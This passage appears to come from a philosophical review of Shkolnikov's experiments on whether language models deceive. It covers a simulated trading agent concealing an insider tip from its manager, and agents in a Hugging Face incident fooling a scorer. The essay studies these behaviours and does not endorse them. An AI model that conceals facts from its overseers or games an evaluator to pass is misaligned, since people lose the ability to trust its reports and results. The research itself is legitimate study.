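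Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, for similar mistakes of interpretation. In one experiment, Shkolnikov instructed the model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text was the same in every run, so the model's state was also the same and could not have contained a different secret choice each time. When later asked for its choice, the model gave answers spread across the ten options, with explanations that fitted whichever option it gave. Those explanations cannot be accurate accounts of why the model made its secret choice, because it had not made one. When the instructions specified a secret choice at the start, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

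Another experiment cast the model as Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after a tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov varied whether Amy already knew about the tip and measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that concealed it before the model picked an answer. If misleading Amy is the model's reason for concealing the tip, the preference should be stronger when she does not know about it. The preference was stronger in that case by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

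This satisfies the second and third parts of the test, but the result depends heavily on wording. When concealing the tip meant answering "no", Amy's ignorance raised the preference by 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When the question was reversed so that concealing meant answering "yes", the increases were only 8 points and 1 point. What Amy knows influences Gemma under both wordings, but almost all the evidence for Qwen comes from the first.

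Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. This made concealment more likely when it protected Alpha's gains, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. If the objective were guiding the answers, it should have made concealment less likely when concealment would lose the gains, but it still made concealment slightly more likely, by 3 and 4 points. This suggests that the words about returns changed the models' behaviour without serving as their goal. However, the models did poorly on questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs, so they may have failed the first part of the test. If they did, we can learn little from the third part.

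In a final comparison, some prompts gave Alpha only an objective and a motive for concealment, while others also told it what to say to Amy. Supplying this tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the objective and motive were far from enough to produce the same behaviour. Shkolnikov notes that this does not rule out models working out a deceptive tactic for themselves, and that a tactic missing from the prompt could still have come from training.

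Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and compares this with Davidson's view that a reason must causally explain the act. On this account, training and the current input explain everything a model does, so its behaviour gives no evidence of a further objective of its own. Shkolnikov says the same about the Hugging Face incident, in which the task supplied the objective and a surrounding program kept the agents working on it.

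The comparison with Davidson supports a weaker claim than this. Davidson requires the reason to cause the act, wherever the reason came from. An employee who books the cheapest hotel because her employer told her to save money still chooses it for its price. Shkolnikov gives the example of someone who reads out a misleading script that another person wrote. She is not deceiving anyone if she doesn't understand the script, but she is if she understands it and reads it in order to mislead, even though the words and the plan came from someone else.

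Human aims also have outside causes. Evolution gave people hunger and thirst, and a woman may want to be a doctor because her mother was one. If outside causes prevented an aim from being a person's own, nobody would have aims of their own. Even if genes and upbringing fully explained her career, the woman could still have had a reason to study medicine, because those causes worked partly by giving her that reason. Training could give a model reasons in the same way.

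Shkolnikov could answer that a person's aims last, while a model drops Alpha's objective as soon as the conversation ends. The woman who wants to be a doctor can weigh this aim against others and give it up if she decides it is a mistake. This is a real difference, but it concerns what happens to an aim after someone has acquired it. An aim trained into a model's weights could persist across conversations and might compete with the aims in the prompt. But if an aim belongs to a system only when the system has something at stake, lasting would not be enough to make it the model's own.

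The Hugging Face agents are a harder case than Alpha because their instructions did not include fooling the scorer. The instructions were to exploit one specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents may have inferred from the task that they should fool the scorer, or training may have left them with a general tendency to seek a passing score by any means. Researchers could compare these explanations by giving the same model unrelated tasks, some with a scorer and some without, and checking whether it looks for ways to pass when the prompt gives it no reason to care about the score.
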